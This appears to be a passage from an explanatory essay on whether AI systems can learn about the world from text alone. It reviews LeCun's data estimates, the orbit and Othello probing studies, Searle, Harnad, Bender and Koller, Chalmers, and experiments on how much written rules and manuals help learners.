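Another argument for watching starts from how much data the eyes take in. Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company that builds world models, often compares the data a language model is trained on with the data a four-year-old child has seen. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) estimated that the child had taken in about 50 times as much. In slides from September 2025, LeCun (2025) gave almost equal amounts for the two.

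| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces of text in training | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per piece | 2 | 3 |
| Total bytes of text | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Child's waking hours in four years | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Fibers in the optic nerves | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fiber per second | 10 | 1 |
| Total bytes of vision | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vision divided by text | 58 | 1.3 |

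Most of the change comes from the assumed rate per nerve fiber, which LeCun cut to a tenth. The amount of text also grew four and a half times. On the later figures, a child needs about 12,500 hours, or just over three years, to see more data than the model, up from about 300 hours on the earlier ones.

Measurements support the lower rate. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded signals from guinea pig retinas while showing them motion in natural scenes. According to Live Science, they calculated that the retina's roughly 100,000 output cells send about 875,000 bits per second. A human retina has about ten times as many cells, so it would send about 10 million bits per second, or roughly ten bits (a little over one byte) per cell per second. Over 16,000 hours, two eyes would send about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

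So LeCun's later arithmetic is correct, but it measures a channel's capacity, not how much anyone learns through it. An hour of staring at the ceiling counts for as many bytes as an hour of watching someone cook. LeCun acknowledged part of this in a talk reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, where he described video as redundant but dense with information about how the world works. Text is redundant too, and his comparison doesn't adjust for redundancy in either.

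The volume of visual data may matter little. In *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data*, researchers trained a video model on recordings that partly capture what a child sees, and it performed comparably to the leading models with 0.01 percent as much data. People don't seem to use most of the visual data they receive either. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* estimates the speed of human thought at ten bits per second or less, while the eyes deliver about 20 million bits per second.

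A byte count also doesn't show which questions the data can help answer. The sentence "Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws predict" is less than 100 bytes long, but no child has discovered this from the 10¹⁴ bytes they take in by looking around the house. Looking around does teach children things that very few books explain, such as what a wet sock does when you drop it.

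### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

An ideal reasoner that watched enough orbits should find Newton's law, because one short law that covers millions of solar systems takes fewer bits to describe than a collection of special rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an actual neural network would do the same.

They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded each planet's position at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of symbols, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbols. The data contained no words. The network's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

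Then Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by giving it a new task with only a few examples. Someone who understands Newton's law can work out the force on a planet almost anywhere after seeing a few cases. The researchers gave the network 1 percent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did badly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and didn't depend on distance.

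The test wasn't too hard. Vafa and colleagues gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a simple method that averages the two most similar known cases, and the same search then recovered Newton's law every time.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Networks trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. But when the researchers trained the networks to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions were often wrong yet allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. A network needs to know only part of the position to predict a legal move, and these networks had apparently learned little more than that.

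Reading about Newton didn't obviously help either. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the orbits from five solar systems with about 2 percent of the force values filled in. The models had surely seen Newton's law many times in training, yet most of their guesses were poor. The test was small, and the instructions didn't identify the numbers as forces, so it is weak evidence about what models can learn from text.

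Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the original failure on the way the network received its data. At the start of training, nothing in a network encodes the fact that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. They found that the trained network had only partly learned this. In its internal map, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clumps, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on one.

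The researchers built a simpler version of the task with a single planet. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, gave the network only the last two positions, and added noise to the training data, because otherwise small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They could then read the gravitational force from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.999 (a perfect fit would be 1). When they gave the network the last 100 positions instead, the fit for force fell to about 0.9, but they could read off the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an *R*² of about 0.998. The network worked somewhat like Newton when it had two positions and more like Kepler, who described the ellipses without explaining them, when it had 100.

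The Kepler-like network predicted better because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise, so training a network purely to predict did not favor Newton's approach. Liu and colleagues got that approach by removing most of the data. They knew how much to leave because Newton's equations need exactly two positions, and they knew to look for force. The network therefore had a lot of help from people who had already studied physics. But none of that help came as language, and assuming that only the recent past matters is a fairly obvious thing for a system without language to try.

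### Watching and experimenting

When a single planet goes around a fixed sun, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same positions, so more video of the same orbit won't help anyone choose between them. Their predictions differ when something new happens, such as another heavy body passing close by. An experimenter can often arrange a similar event instead of having to wait for one, as a reasoner that only watches must.

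titotal's example is Henry Cavendish, who measured the gravitational pull between metal balls in a laboratory in the 1790s. The apparatus included balls of about 160 kilograms, a suspended rod that twisted very slightly when they attracted smaller ones, and an enclosure to keep out drafts. Nobody could make that measurement by accident. Each part of the equipment was there to isolate one tiny force from everything else that moves a ball.

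The formula 2*p*(1 − *p*) shows how much Cavendish gained from his experiment. The rival explanations of a falling apple predict the same next frame, so its probability is close to 1 and seeing it rules out almost nothing. But they make different predictions about whether the rod will twist. A reasoner that gave even odds to attraction between masses could expect one look at the rod to rule out about half of the remaining probability. Yudkowsky's long list of hypotheses would also help here, since a machine that had already thought of general relativity would know that Mercury was worth observing.

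Watching can replace an experiment if the right conditions occur naturally and the observer has a good enough instrument. People have studied Mercury's motion, for example, without ever moving the planet. One reader pointed out to titotal that astronomers discover planets around other stars from a slight periodic dimming of the starlight. titotal replied that they can interpret the dimming only because of physics that people had worked out through experiments on Earth.

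titotal's argument is that intelligence can't make up for missing observations, but those observations don't have to come in words. A language-free system with a laboratory could hang up its own metal balls and watch the rod twist, though it would be much quicker to read Cavendish's result.

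## Whether text alone can teach a machine about the world

A machine that reads Cavendish's result does not need to repeat his experiment, provided that reading gives it the knowledge. Critics doubt that it does. They argue that to a machine that has only text, "copper" is a string of letters that often appears near "wire" and "conducts", and that the machine has no access to what these words stand for.

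Some critics, mostly philosophers, doubt that a machine trained only on text would understand anything, however well it performed. Others have doubted that it could even perform well. Superintelligence is judged by performance, so the second doubt, if correct, would be the more serious objection to relying on text alone.

### A room and a dictionary

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are some background information, a story, and questions about the story, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese.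 A computer running these rules as a program would only be doing what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

One reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorize the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle says some of the Chinese symbols would then come from the camera, and some of those he handed back would move the robot's legs, but he would still be following the same rules without knowing this.

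If Searle is right that giving a robot a camera adds no understanding, then a language-free system in a laboratory understands no more than a machine trained on text, and his argument gives no reason to prefer one way of learning to the other. The argument also starts with a program that already answers as well as a native speaker, and leaves open how the program came to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, its target is the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role rather than by what it is made of. Someone could accept Searle's argument and still expect a machine trained on chemistry books to answer chemistry questions correctly.

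In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asks how a learner could get from symbols to meanings. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. He thinks this would be hard for someone who already speaks another language, although people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it by drawing on a language they know and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language. Such a learner lacks *grounding*, a connection between symbols and the things they stand for, through perception, action or another causal link.

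Harnad's proposed solution begins with the senses. A learner stores copies of the shapes that horses cast on its retina, then learns to detect the features that separate horses from everything else. The word "horse" becomes the name of whatever sets off that detector. The learner can then use words it has grounded this way to learn new ones. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can read that a zebra is a horse with stripes and recognize a zebra at first sight. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applies this to a whole dictionary. If a reader already knows enough of the defining words in some other way, looking up a word no longer leads to an endless chain of definitions. This account weighs against the order claim, though it gives reading a large role once some words are grounded.

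It is less clear whether the problem affects language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he hoped to solve the problem by combining such programs with neural networks. A language model is a neural network, but its input is text, so a version of the problem remains. The textbook *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded.

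A library contains much that a dictionary lacks, such as timetables, recipes, court records and laboratory reports. Many of the patterns in these texts come from the world rather than from the language. For example, "ice" often appears near "winter" because water freezes in the cold, not because of a rule of English.

Such patterns still can't settle everything. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text. A reader without senses would learn that most people write with their left hand and that English runs from right to left across the page, and no text would contradict this. The reader could learn how handedness, the heart's position and the direction of writing relate to one another, but not which side is which, even though a single labeled photograph would show it.

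### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish *form*, such as marks on a page, from *meaning*, the relation between an expression and what people use it to communicate. They define this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* might be "Open the window!" and *i* the speaker's wish for someone to open a particular window. Text contains only the first half of each pair, so they conclude that nobody could reconstruct the relation from any amount of text. They argue that a machine trained only on text would eventually fail in practice too.

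In their famous thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

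While they make small talk, A doesn't notice that O is replying in B's place. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions, and asks how well B's works. O doesn't know what rope and coconuts are and can't build anything, but B has often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with similar wording, so O sends that, and A may well accept it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller think O must fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words with real sticks and real bears. They gave the question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store.

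O has read very little, though. The two islanders may never have discussed bears, while other people have written at length about bears, sticks and weapons. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But that is true only of a learner that memorizes, whereas a child who has learned to add can solve sums they have never seen.

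Bender and Koller also made a testable prediction about addition. GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" five times and never answered eight. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. The same year, Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 answered two-digit additions with 100 percent accuracy after seeing some worked examples in its input. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so it was the kind of system Bender and Koller meant, and their prediction was wrong.

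Bender and Koller also accept limits to their argument. In one thought experiment, they imagine a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub and then asked to run a program. They argue that it would fail because code alone contains no information about what programs output. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes *unit tests*, short programs that check whether other code gives the expected output. Bender and Koller agree that a model might learn what Java means from these tests, but only if a developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them, which they count as partial grounding. They also exempt systems trained on reading-comprehension questions with the correct answers attached. Most current models have been trained with worked examples and rewards as well as raw text, and many with images, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them.

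Bender and Koller find support in how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers pick up a new word when the speaker is attending to the same object as they are, but not when the speaker is behind a screen. This is good evidence about children, but television has pictures as well as words, so the Dutch children had something to look at and lacked someone to interact with.

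### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a mind can think without senses, contrary to what much of this debate assumes. He starts with an extreme case, a *pure thinker* that has never had any senses and can't form mental images. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Ibn Sina described a similar case, in which a man created in midair, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, would still affirm that he existed.

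Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could also think about itself, about causes and laws, and abstractly about the outside world. For example, it could think that there are quantities *q*, *r* and *s* related by a certain law. It could not fully grasp "red" or "loud". Arguably, it also could not think about water or Barack Obama in particular, since nothing connects it to either.

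Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a being that thinks without senses, and that anyone who thinks it impossible should identify what rules it out. One candidate is the theory that every concept is partly made of sensory experience. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports this for some concepts, such as red, but not for others, such as two. He admits that the argument is quick, and he doesn't claim that any existing language model thinks. The argument only removes one reason to say that no language model could think.

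Suppose the pure thinker can also receive and send text, and it reads that Obama was president from January 2009 and comes from Hawaii. Chalmers thinks it can then have thoughts about Obama, because the name reached the text through a causal chain of people who had dealings with him or had heard of him from others. Most people who have an opinion about Obama are connected to him in the same way. The chain only determines whom the name refers to, and doesn't guarantee that what anyone has written about him is true.

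The thinker still wouldn't fully grasp "red", but Chalmers doubts that this matters much for answering questions. OpenAI tested a text-only version of GPT-4 and one that also handled images, and the two usually scored about the same on exams such as those from law schools. That is weak evidence, because few law questions depend on what anything looks like.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree with Harnad that grounding is necessary but deny that it requires a body. They define intelligence as having motivation, predicting signals, understanding causes, and learning from experience. They think language models prove that prediction is possible without grounding, but that the other three abilities require an environment that exists independently of the symbols and responds consistently to what the system does. For instance, a program can't pursue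 a goal unless something determines which outcomes count as better.

That environment can be entirely digital. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that browses the internet, writes and runs software, and has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes, compare the returns from different services, and ask a person to get it past websites that block bots. It has no body, but it gets feedback when its software crashes or a customer pays.

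They leave open whether text alone can provide grounding, so their argument doesn't show that text training is enough. It does suggest that text training lacks feedback rather than sight. Much of the feedback in their example, such as an error message, is itself text. They probably go too far in claiming that a purely predictive model has no ordering of symbols as good or bad. People often write about what they want and what disappoints them, and a model has to capture much of this to predict what they will write next. It could represent what people value without having a goal of its own.

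### When the meaning is recoverable, and when it isn't

The disagreement about unit tests led to a mathematical result. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied *assertions*, statements that two expressions have the same value in a given context. After the line "x = 3", for example, a programmer might assert that x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to hold, so these assertions are indirect evidence about what the code does. English sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" are similar.

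To find the limits of this evidence, Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with more information than any library could provide. It can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets the right answer. It must then store a representation of each expression. The learner has *emulated* the language if a second program, which can't make queries, can determine from two stored representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

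A language is *transparent*, in their strong sense, if each expression has the same value wherever it can validly appear. Arithmetic is transparent because 2 + 6 equals 8 in any formula. Most programming languages are not, because x can be 3 in one program and 50 in another. English isn't either, because "she" can refer to anyone female.

Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can emulate every transparent language, and the method is simple. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. Suppose the list of valid strings begins

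1, 2, 3, 1+1, 1+2, 2+1.

To represent 2+1, the learner asks whether it equals 1 (no), 2 (no) and 3 (yes), so it stores position 3. This search always ends, because every expression equals itself. The learner also stores position 3 for 1+2, and it stores position 2 for 1+1. The second program can now tell that 2+1 equals 1+2 but not 1+1, even though nobody has shown the learner three of anything.

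The example also shows how limited this kind of "meaning" is. If "1" stood for two apples, "2" for four and "3" for six, every answer would be the same, since 2 + 4 = 6 just as 1 + 2 = 3. The learner has worked out how the numerals relate to one another but not what they stand for, much like the reader who can't tell left from right.

Without transparency, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that differ only in the value of a hidden number *M*, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages test whether a number *n* is less than *M*. The learner has to work out whether "*n* is less than *M*" always has the same value as "True". It tries 10, then 1,000, then a million, and the answer is always yes. These answers fit both an infinite *M* and *M* = 1,000,001. *M* could always be one more than the largest number the learner has tried, so no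 finite number of questions is enough.

The proof is correct, but it reveals less about text than it seems to. A robot that ran the programs itself and watched the screen would also have to draw a universal conclusion from a finite number of cases. The definition of emulation also allows no mistakes. If nobody ever used a number above a million, the learner could find *M*, or find that it lies beyond that range, in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues describe this shortcut, and they don't claim to have proved anything about English, though they expected English to be harder than code.

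Real text comes without a helper to answer questions, but a learner can exploit its writers' habits. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that if writers follow certain principles of efficient communication, a perfect model of their text contains enough information to determine which sentences imply which others. Roughly, someone who has written "She owns a poodle" has little reason to add "She owns a dog", so if that addition is rare, this is a clue that the first sentence implies the second. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tried this kind of test on real language models. It worked well above chance, but in the opposite direction, with implied sentences more likely to be added rather than less. This is apparently because people do repeat what they have already implied, for instance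 when they explain something.

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested whether real networks learn what the theorem allows. They invented a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not", and trained two small networks on hundreds of millions of equations such as (T and F) = (F or F). One network predicted the next symbol, as GPT-2 does, and the other filled in missing symbols, as Google's BERT does. T and F never appeared alone on one side of an equation, so the training data never directly stated a formula's value.

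The researchers then used a *probe*, a small separate program that learns to extract information from a network's internal activity, to decide whether two new formulas had the same value. They also tested the networks directly by checking whether each network gave a higher probability to the right value for a new formula. Guessing would score 50 percent on either test. They repeated everything with a version of the language in which "not" could change what T and F meant elsewhere in the formula.

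| Network | Test | Fixed meanings | Shifting meanings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts the next symbol | Simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Predicts the next symbol | Direct | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Fills in missing symbols | Simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Fills in missing symbols | Direct | 95.4% | 50.4% |

So both networks learned to evaluate formulas from prediction alone when the meanings were fixed, and shifting meanings made this harder, as the theory suggests. The choice of text also mattered. The next-symbol network scored about 99 percent on the simple probe when the training data also contained each formula set equal to itself and each equation in reverse, but it did no better than guessing without these extra lines.

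Wu and colleagues also tested a case of shifting meaning in English. Superman is Clark Kent, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. They found no sign of this distinction in GPT-2 or BERT. Those models are now very old, and the result is mainly useful as a lesson in method. The probe scored 100 percent on simple sentences, because it could get every answer right by spotting verbs like "wants". Its score fell to about 50 percent when each sentence contained one such verb and one ordinary verb.

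### What researchers have found inside text-trained models

Researchers know exactly what every symbol means in an invented language, but when they study models trained on ordinary records, they have to compare the model's internal representations with facts about the world.

In an early success, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated Othello games, without giving it the board or the rules. On new games, only about 0.01 percent of its top predictions were illegal moves. A probe of the network's internal activity could identify whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate of about 2 percent, compared with roughly 26 percent for an untrained network.

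More convincingly, they then altered the network's internal activity so that the probe would detect a disc of the other color on a chosen square. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using its record of the board. Vafa and colleagues' work on Othello suggests that this record need not be complete.

Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), looked for representations of location and time in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They fed the models tens of thousands of place names and fitted a linear formula that converted the internal activity for each name into a latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the formula achieved an *R*² of about 0.91 on places around the world that they hadn't used in the fitting. A similar formula for the death years of historical figures reached about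 0.84. But when they left an entire region out of the fitting, the predicted coordinates for that region became much worse, so some of the geographic information was probably in the formula rather than in the model.

A good fit also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. A list of surnames contains a lot of information about where people's ancestors lived, which the right formula could extract, but the list doesn't use it. Comparing the model with an untrained network helps to rule out a probe that computes the answer itself. Changing the model's internal activity and seeing how its output changes, as in the Othello study, is a better test of use. A failed probe proves little either. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the simple probe found nothing in the network that filled in missing symbols, yet that network could evaluate formulas with 95 percent accuracy.

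Studies of the senses have had mixed results. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities* (2023), Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar two colors, musical pitches or tastes were, identifying each in writing (colors by the codes web designers use). The models' ratings correlated with people's for all six kinds of stimulus, and their color ratings reproduced the color wheel. GPT-4, which had some training on images, had no particular advantage with colors. Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that models trained only on text represent colors and directions in almost the same way as models also trained on images.

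Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, asked language models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word was, had little to do with the senses. Others measured how strongly people experience a thing through sight or smell, or which parts of the body they use with it. The models' ratings were most like people's on the nonsensory scales, less so on the sensory ones, and least of all on those for bodily movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales.

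These findings are compatible. People often write about which colors match or resemble each other, but rarely about how much they use their feet in connection with a flower. Models seem to learn the structure of a sensory domain from text better than they learn what it is like to use a body. People blind from birth are a natural comparison, since they also know a lot about how things look. However, rating scales are an indirect measure, and a model that rates movement differently from people might still correctly predict what a particular movement would do.

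A model can also use text about the visual world when it later receives images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100 controlled experiments, varying the text a language model learned from and then connecting the model to a component that processes images. The ability to reason about pictures came mostly from code, mathematics and academic writing, very little of which describes how anything looks. Text describing the visual world also helped, but adding more of it soon made no difference. Recognizing what was in a picture depended more on the image component and the training with images. A system can therefore get much of what it needs for sight from reading, as language models do with much of what they now use to control robots, but some of what it needs for sight has to come from pictures.

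### Other people's experiments

A last doubt about text concerns causes. Suppose a barometer's needle falls on one day in five, and a storm follows 80 percent of those days but only 5 percent of the others. Storms then follow 20 percent of all days. Someone who sees the needle fall should expect a storm with a probability of 0.8. But if they push the needle down on a day chosen at random, the probability remains 0.2. Statisticians write the first quantity as *P*(storm | needle low) and the second as *P*(storm | *do*(needle low)).

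In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model learns only the first kind of probability, because it trains on a fixed body of text and never acts.

A model can learn about interventions from text without acting itself, because the people who wrote the text did act. A library contains reports of clinical trials in which researchers chose at random who got the drug, complaints from programmers who changed one line and watched the program crash, and Cavendish's report on his experiment with metal balls. A reader of the sentence "We pushed the needle down ten times and no storm came" learns the result of an intervention without touching a barometer. Lampinen and colleagues point out in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023) that a learner can be passive even though its data come from people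 who intervened.

They also showed that a passive learner can pick up how to experiment. They trained a network to imitate an expert who first changed variables one at a time to see what they affected, then used the results to pursue a goal. During training, one variable never influenced a second one. At test time it did, and the network discovered this by experimenting and then used it. Language models could do something similar after seeing a few examples of experiments with explanations. All of these systems had to be able to act at test time. They had learned from the records how to find causes, which is more useful than a list of causes in a situation that nobody has described.

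Alaswad and colleagues wrote the rules of a new game in ordinary English, converted them into a simulator that tracked the exact state of play, and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. These agents won about 79 percent of their games, while language models working from the text won about 11 percent, often because they lost track of the state or tried invalid moves. The comparison was uneven, since the successful agents received the exact state and could practice. The simulator added nothing to the written rules, so the text contained everything needed to predict the effects of each move. The language models lacked a reliable way to keep track of those effects.

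Text can only contain the results of experiments that someone has carried out and written up, and people are more likely to write up the ones that worked. O could learn a great deal about catapults from a good engineering library, but if A's design is new, somebody has to test it by launching a coconut.

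## Experiments that give a learner text or withhold it

An experimenter can measure how much a manual helps a learner without deciding whether the learner really understands it. The experimenter gives two groups the same task, gives only one group the manual, and counts the attempts each group needs. If the efficiency claim is right, the group with the manual should need fewer attempts.

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on people and on a computer model, using ten simple video games. Each game looks like a grid of colored squares, and players have to discover the rules and the objective. For example, yellow squares might be deadly, or pushing two objects together might create a useful third one. Each game has four levels, and players have a limited number of lives. The researchers split 120 people into three groups of 40. One group learned only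 by playing, the second also read a message from someone who had already played the game, and the third also read messages that the computer model had written.

### Advice as evidence

The model learns a game by working out its rules. It always has 20 candidate rulebooks, each of which is a small program that it can run as a game. A game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible rulebooks, far too many to check, so the model keeps changing one rule at a time and tends to keep the changes that improve the fit. It scores a rulebook *T* using Bayes' rule:

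*P*(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ *P*(*E* | *T*) × *P*(*L* | *T*) × *P*(*T*)

Here *E* is the model's experience in the game and *L* is the advice. *P*(*T*) is higher for rulebooks with fewer rules. To estimate *P*(*E* | *T*), the model replays its moves 20 times in the game that *T* describes and counts how often the same things happen. The model uses Meta's language model LLaMA 3.1 to get *P*(*L* | *T*), the probability that someone who believed rulebook *T* would have written that advice.

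Suppose two rulebooks fit the model's experience equally well, but yellow is deadly in one and harmless in the other. If someone who believes yellow is deadly would write "avoid yellow" 30 percent of the time, and someone who believes it is harmless would write it 1 percent of the time, that message makes the deadly version 30 times as likely as the other. The model has learned this without losing a life, though it could have learned the same thing by touching a yellow square. The formula treats language as one source of evidence among others, so further experience can outweigh bad advice.

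Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. It helped most in games with hidden mechanics or several dangers. In *relational*, players have to combine objects to make new ones, and those who had read about this found the essential combinations 43 to 83 percent faster. Advice also helped a lot overall in *jaws* and *portals*, which are full of hazards, though human players improved little at *portals*. It helped least in games such as *aliens* and *missileCommand*, which mostly require quick reactions, a skill that reading does little to improve.

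About 11 percent of the human messages contained mistakes. In *avoidGeorge*, one message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the model that received it both avoided green blocks entirely for their first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average in that period. Bad advice can be harmful because a learner who believes it doesn't collect the evidence that would correct it.

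People and the model could also learn from each other's advice. People learned significantly faster with the model's messages than with no advice. They did slightly better with the model's messages than with other people's, though that difference could be chance. The model clearly learned more from model-written messages than from human ones. Human messages often included analogies, encouragement or general tips, such as taking time to look for safe patterns, which human readers could use but the model mostly couldn't.

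In another experiment, Colas and colleagues gave each model player only two lives before it had to write a message to the next player. Over ten generations, performance improved in the eight games that the first generation hadn't already mastered. This is a small version of the cumulative learning that Russell describes in physics. But in *plaqueAttack*, which has two good ways to survive, a message could describe only one, and later players sometimes failed to explore the other.

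Without advice, the model still solved all ten games within ten lives, and the median person solved nine. So advice made learning faster, but most players didn't need it to learn the games.

### Rules on a card

Several newer tests give current language models the written rules of an unfamiliar puzzle. In *Witness* (2026), each model played the games both with the rules and with an equally long text that only explained the controls and gave general tips about observing and testing hypotheses. This is a particularly good control because any difference in scores is unlikely to come just from having more to read. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 97.8 with the rules, close to the maximum, and 34.1 points lower with the other text. Another model still struggled when it had the rules, so learning them was only part of its problem.

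The benefit also varied widely between readers in *TextQuests* (2025), which tested 20 language models on 25 text-based adventure games. All 20 made more progress with clues than without them. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 70.0 percent of the way through the games on average with clues, up from 37.8 percent, and finished five games instead of none. Claude Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model, only improved from 12.3 to 13.4 percent, probably because it couldn't carry out what the clues suggested.

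*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) interrupted an AI agent during visual puzzles and asked it to state the rules. At the first interruption, the agent got 13.9 percent of the rules right without a rule card and 77.1 percent with one. The agent did learn from playing. Of the 36 rules it ever stated correctly without a card, it first got 29 right after the first interruption. The card gave it at the start much of what it would otherwise have had to discover by playing, and might never have discovered.

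Written rules can also determine whether a model improves with training. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on games presented as images, with or without the rules in the instructions. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes into place and can't pull them back, models hardly improved without the rules but improved steadily with them. Rules also helped in two other games, but models did better at Minesweeper without them, probably because Minesweeper gives models plenty to learn from by revealing numbers after nearly every move, and the written rules may have distracted them or made them too cautious.

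### Earlier experiments with game manuals

Long before these models, *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2012) described a program that played an open-source version of the strategy game Civilization II with the help of the game's official manual. At each step, the program simulated 500 possible continuations of the game and used the results to adjust a neural network that chose its moves. The network also selected the most relevant sentence in the manual and predicted which of its words described an action and which described the situation. If a sentence recommended building cities near rivers, the program could become more likely to try that when a settler stood beside one.

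The researchers helped the program with English by supplying an analysis of each sentence's grammar. Without that analysis, it won 39.6 percent of its games within 100 steps, compared with 53.7 percent for the full version. But it had to play the game to learn how most of the words related to it, so its knowledge of word meanings and of the game developed together. At the start, it could match only 135 words in the manual to labels in the game, and it learned other connections from whether its moves led to better scores. Even without those 135 matches, it won 49.0 percent of its games.

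The best version without a manual won 26.1 percent of games within 100 steps, about half as many as the version with one. In full-length games, the version without a manual won 31.5 percent and the version with one won 65.4 percent. But when Branavan and colleagues put all the manual's words in random order, the program still won 40.3 percent of its 100-step games. So about 14 of the 28 percentage points that the manual added came without any readable advice, probably because the version with a manual had a larger network. The advice itself added about 13 points, which is still a substantial gain but only about half the difference between the two versions.

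Nearly all the manual's benefit came early in the game. When the researchers took the manual away after 50 steps, the program won 53.3 percent of its games, almost the same as with the manual throughout. David Silver, who co-wrote the paper, now leads a company that aims to do without human data. The result fits fairly well with his present view that a machine can learn from human data only what people already know, since the manual was for beginners and had little useful advice for play after the opening.

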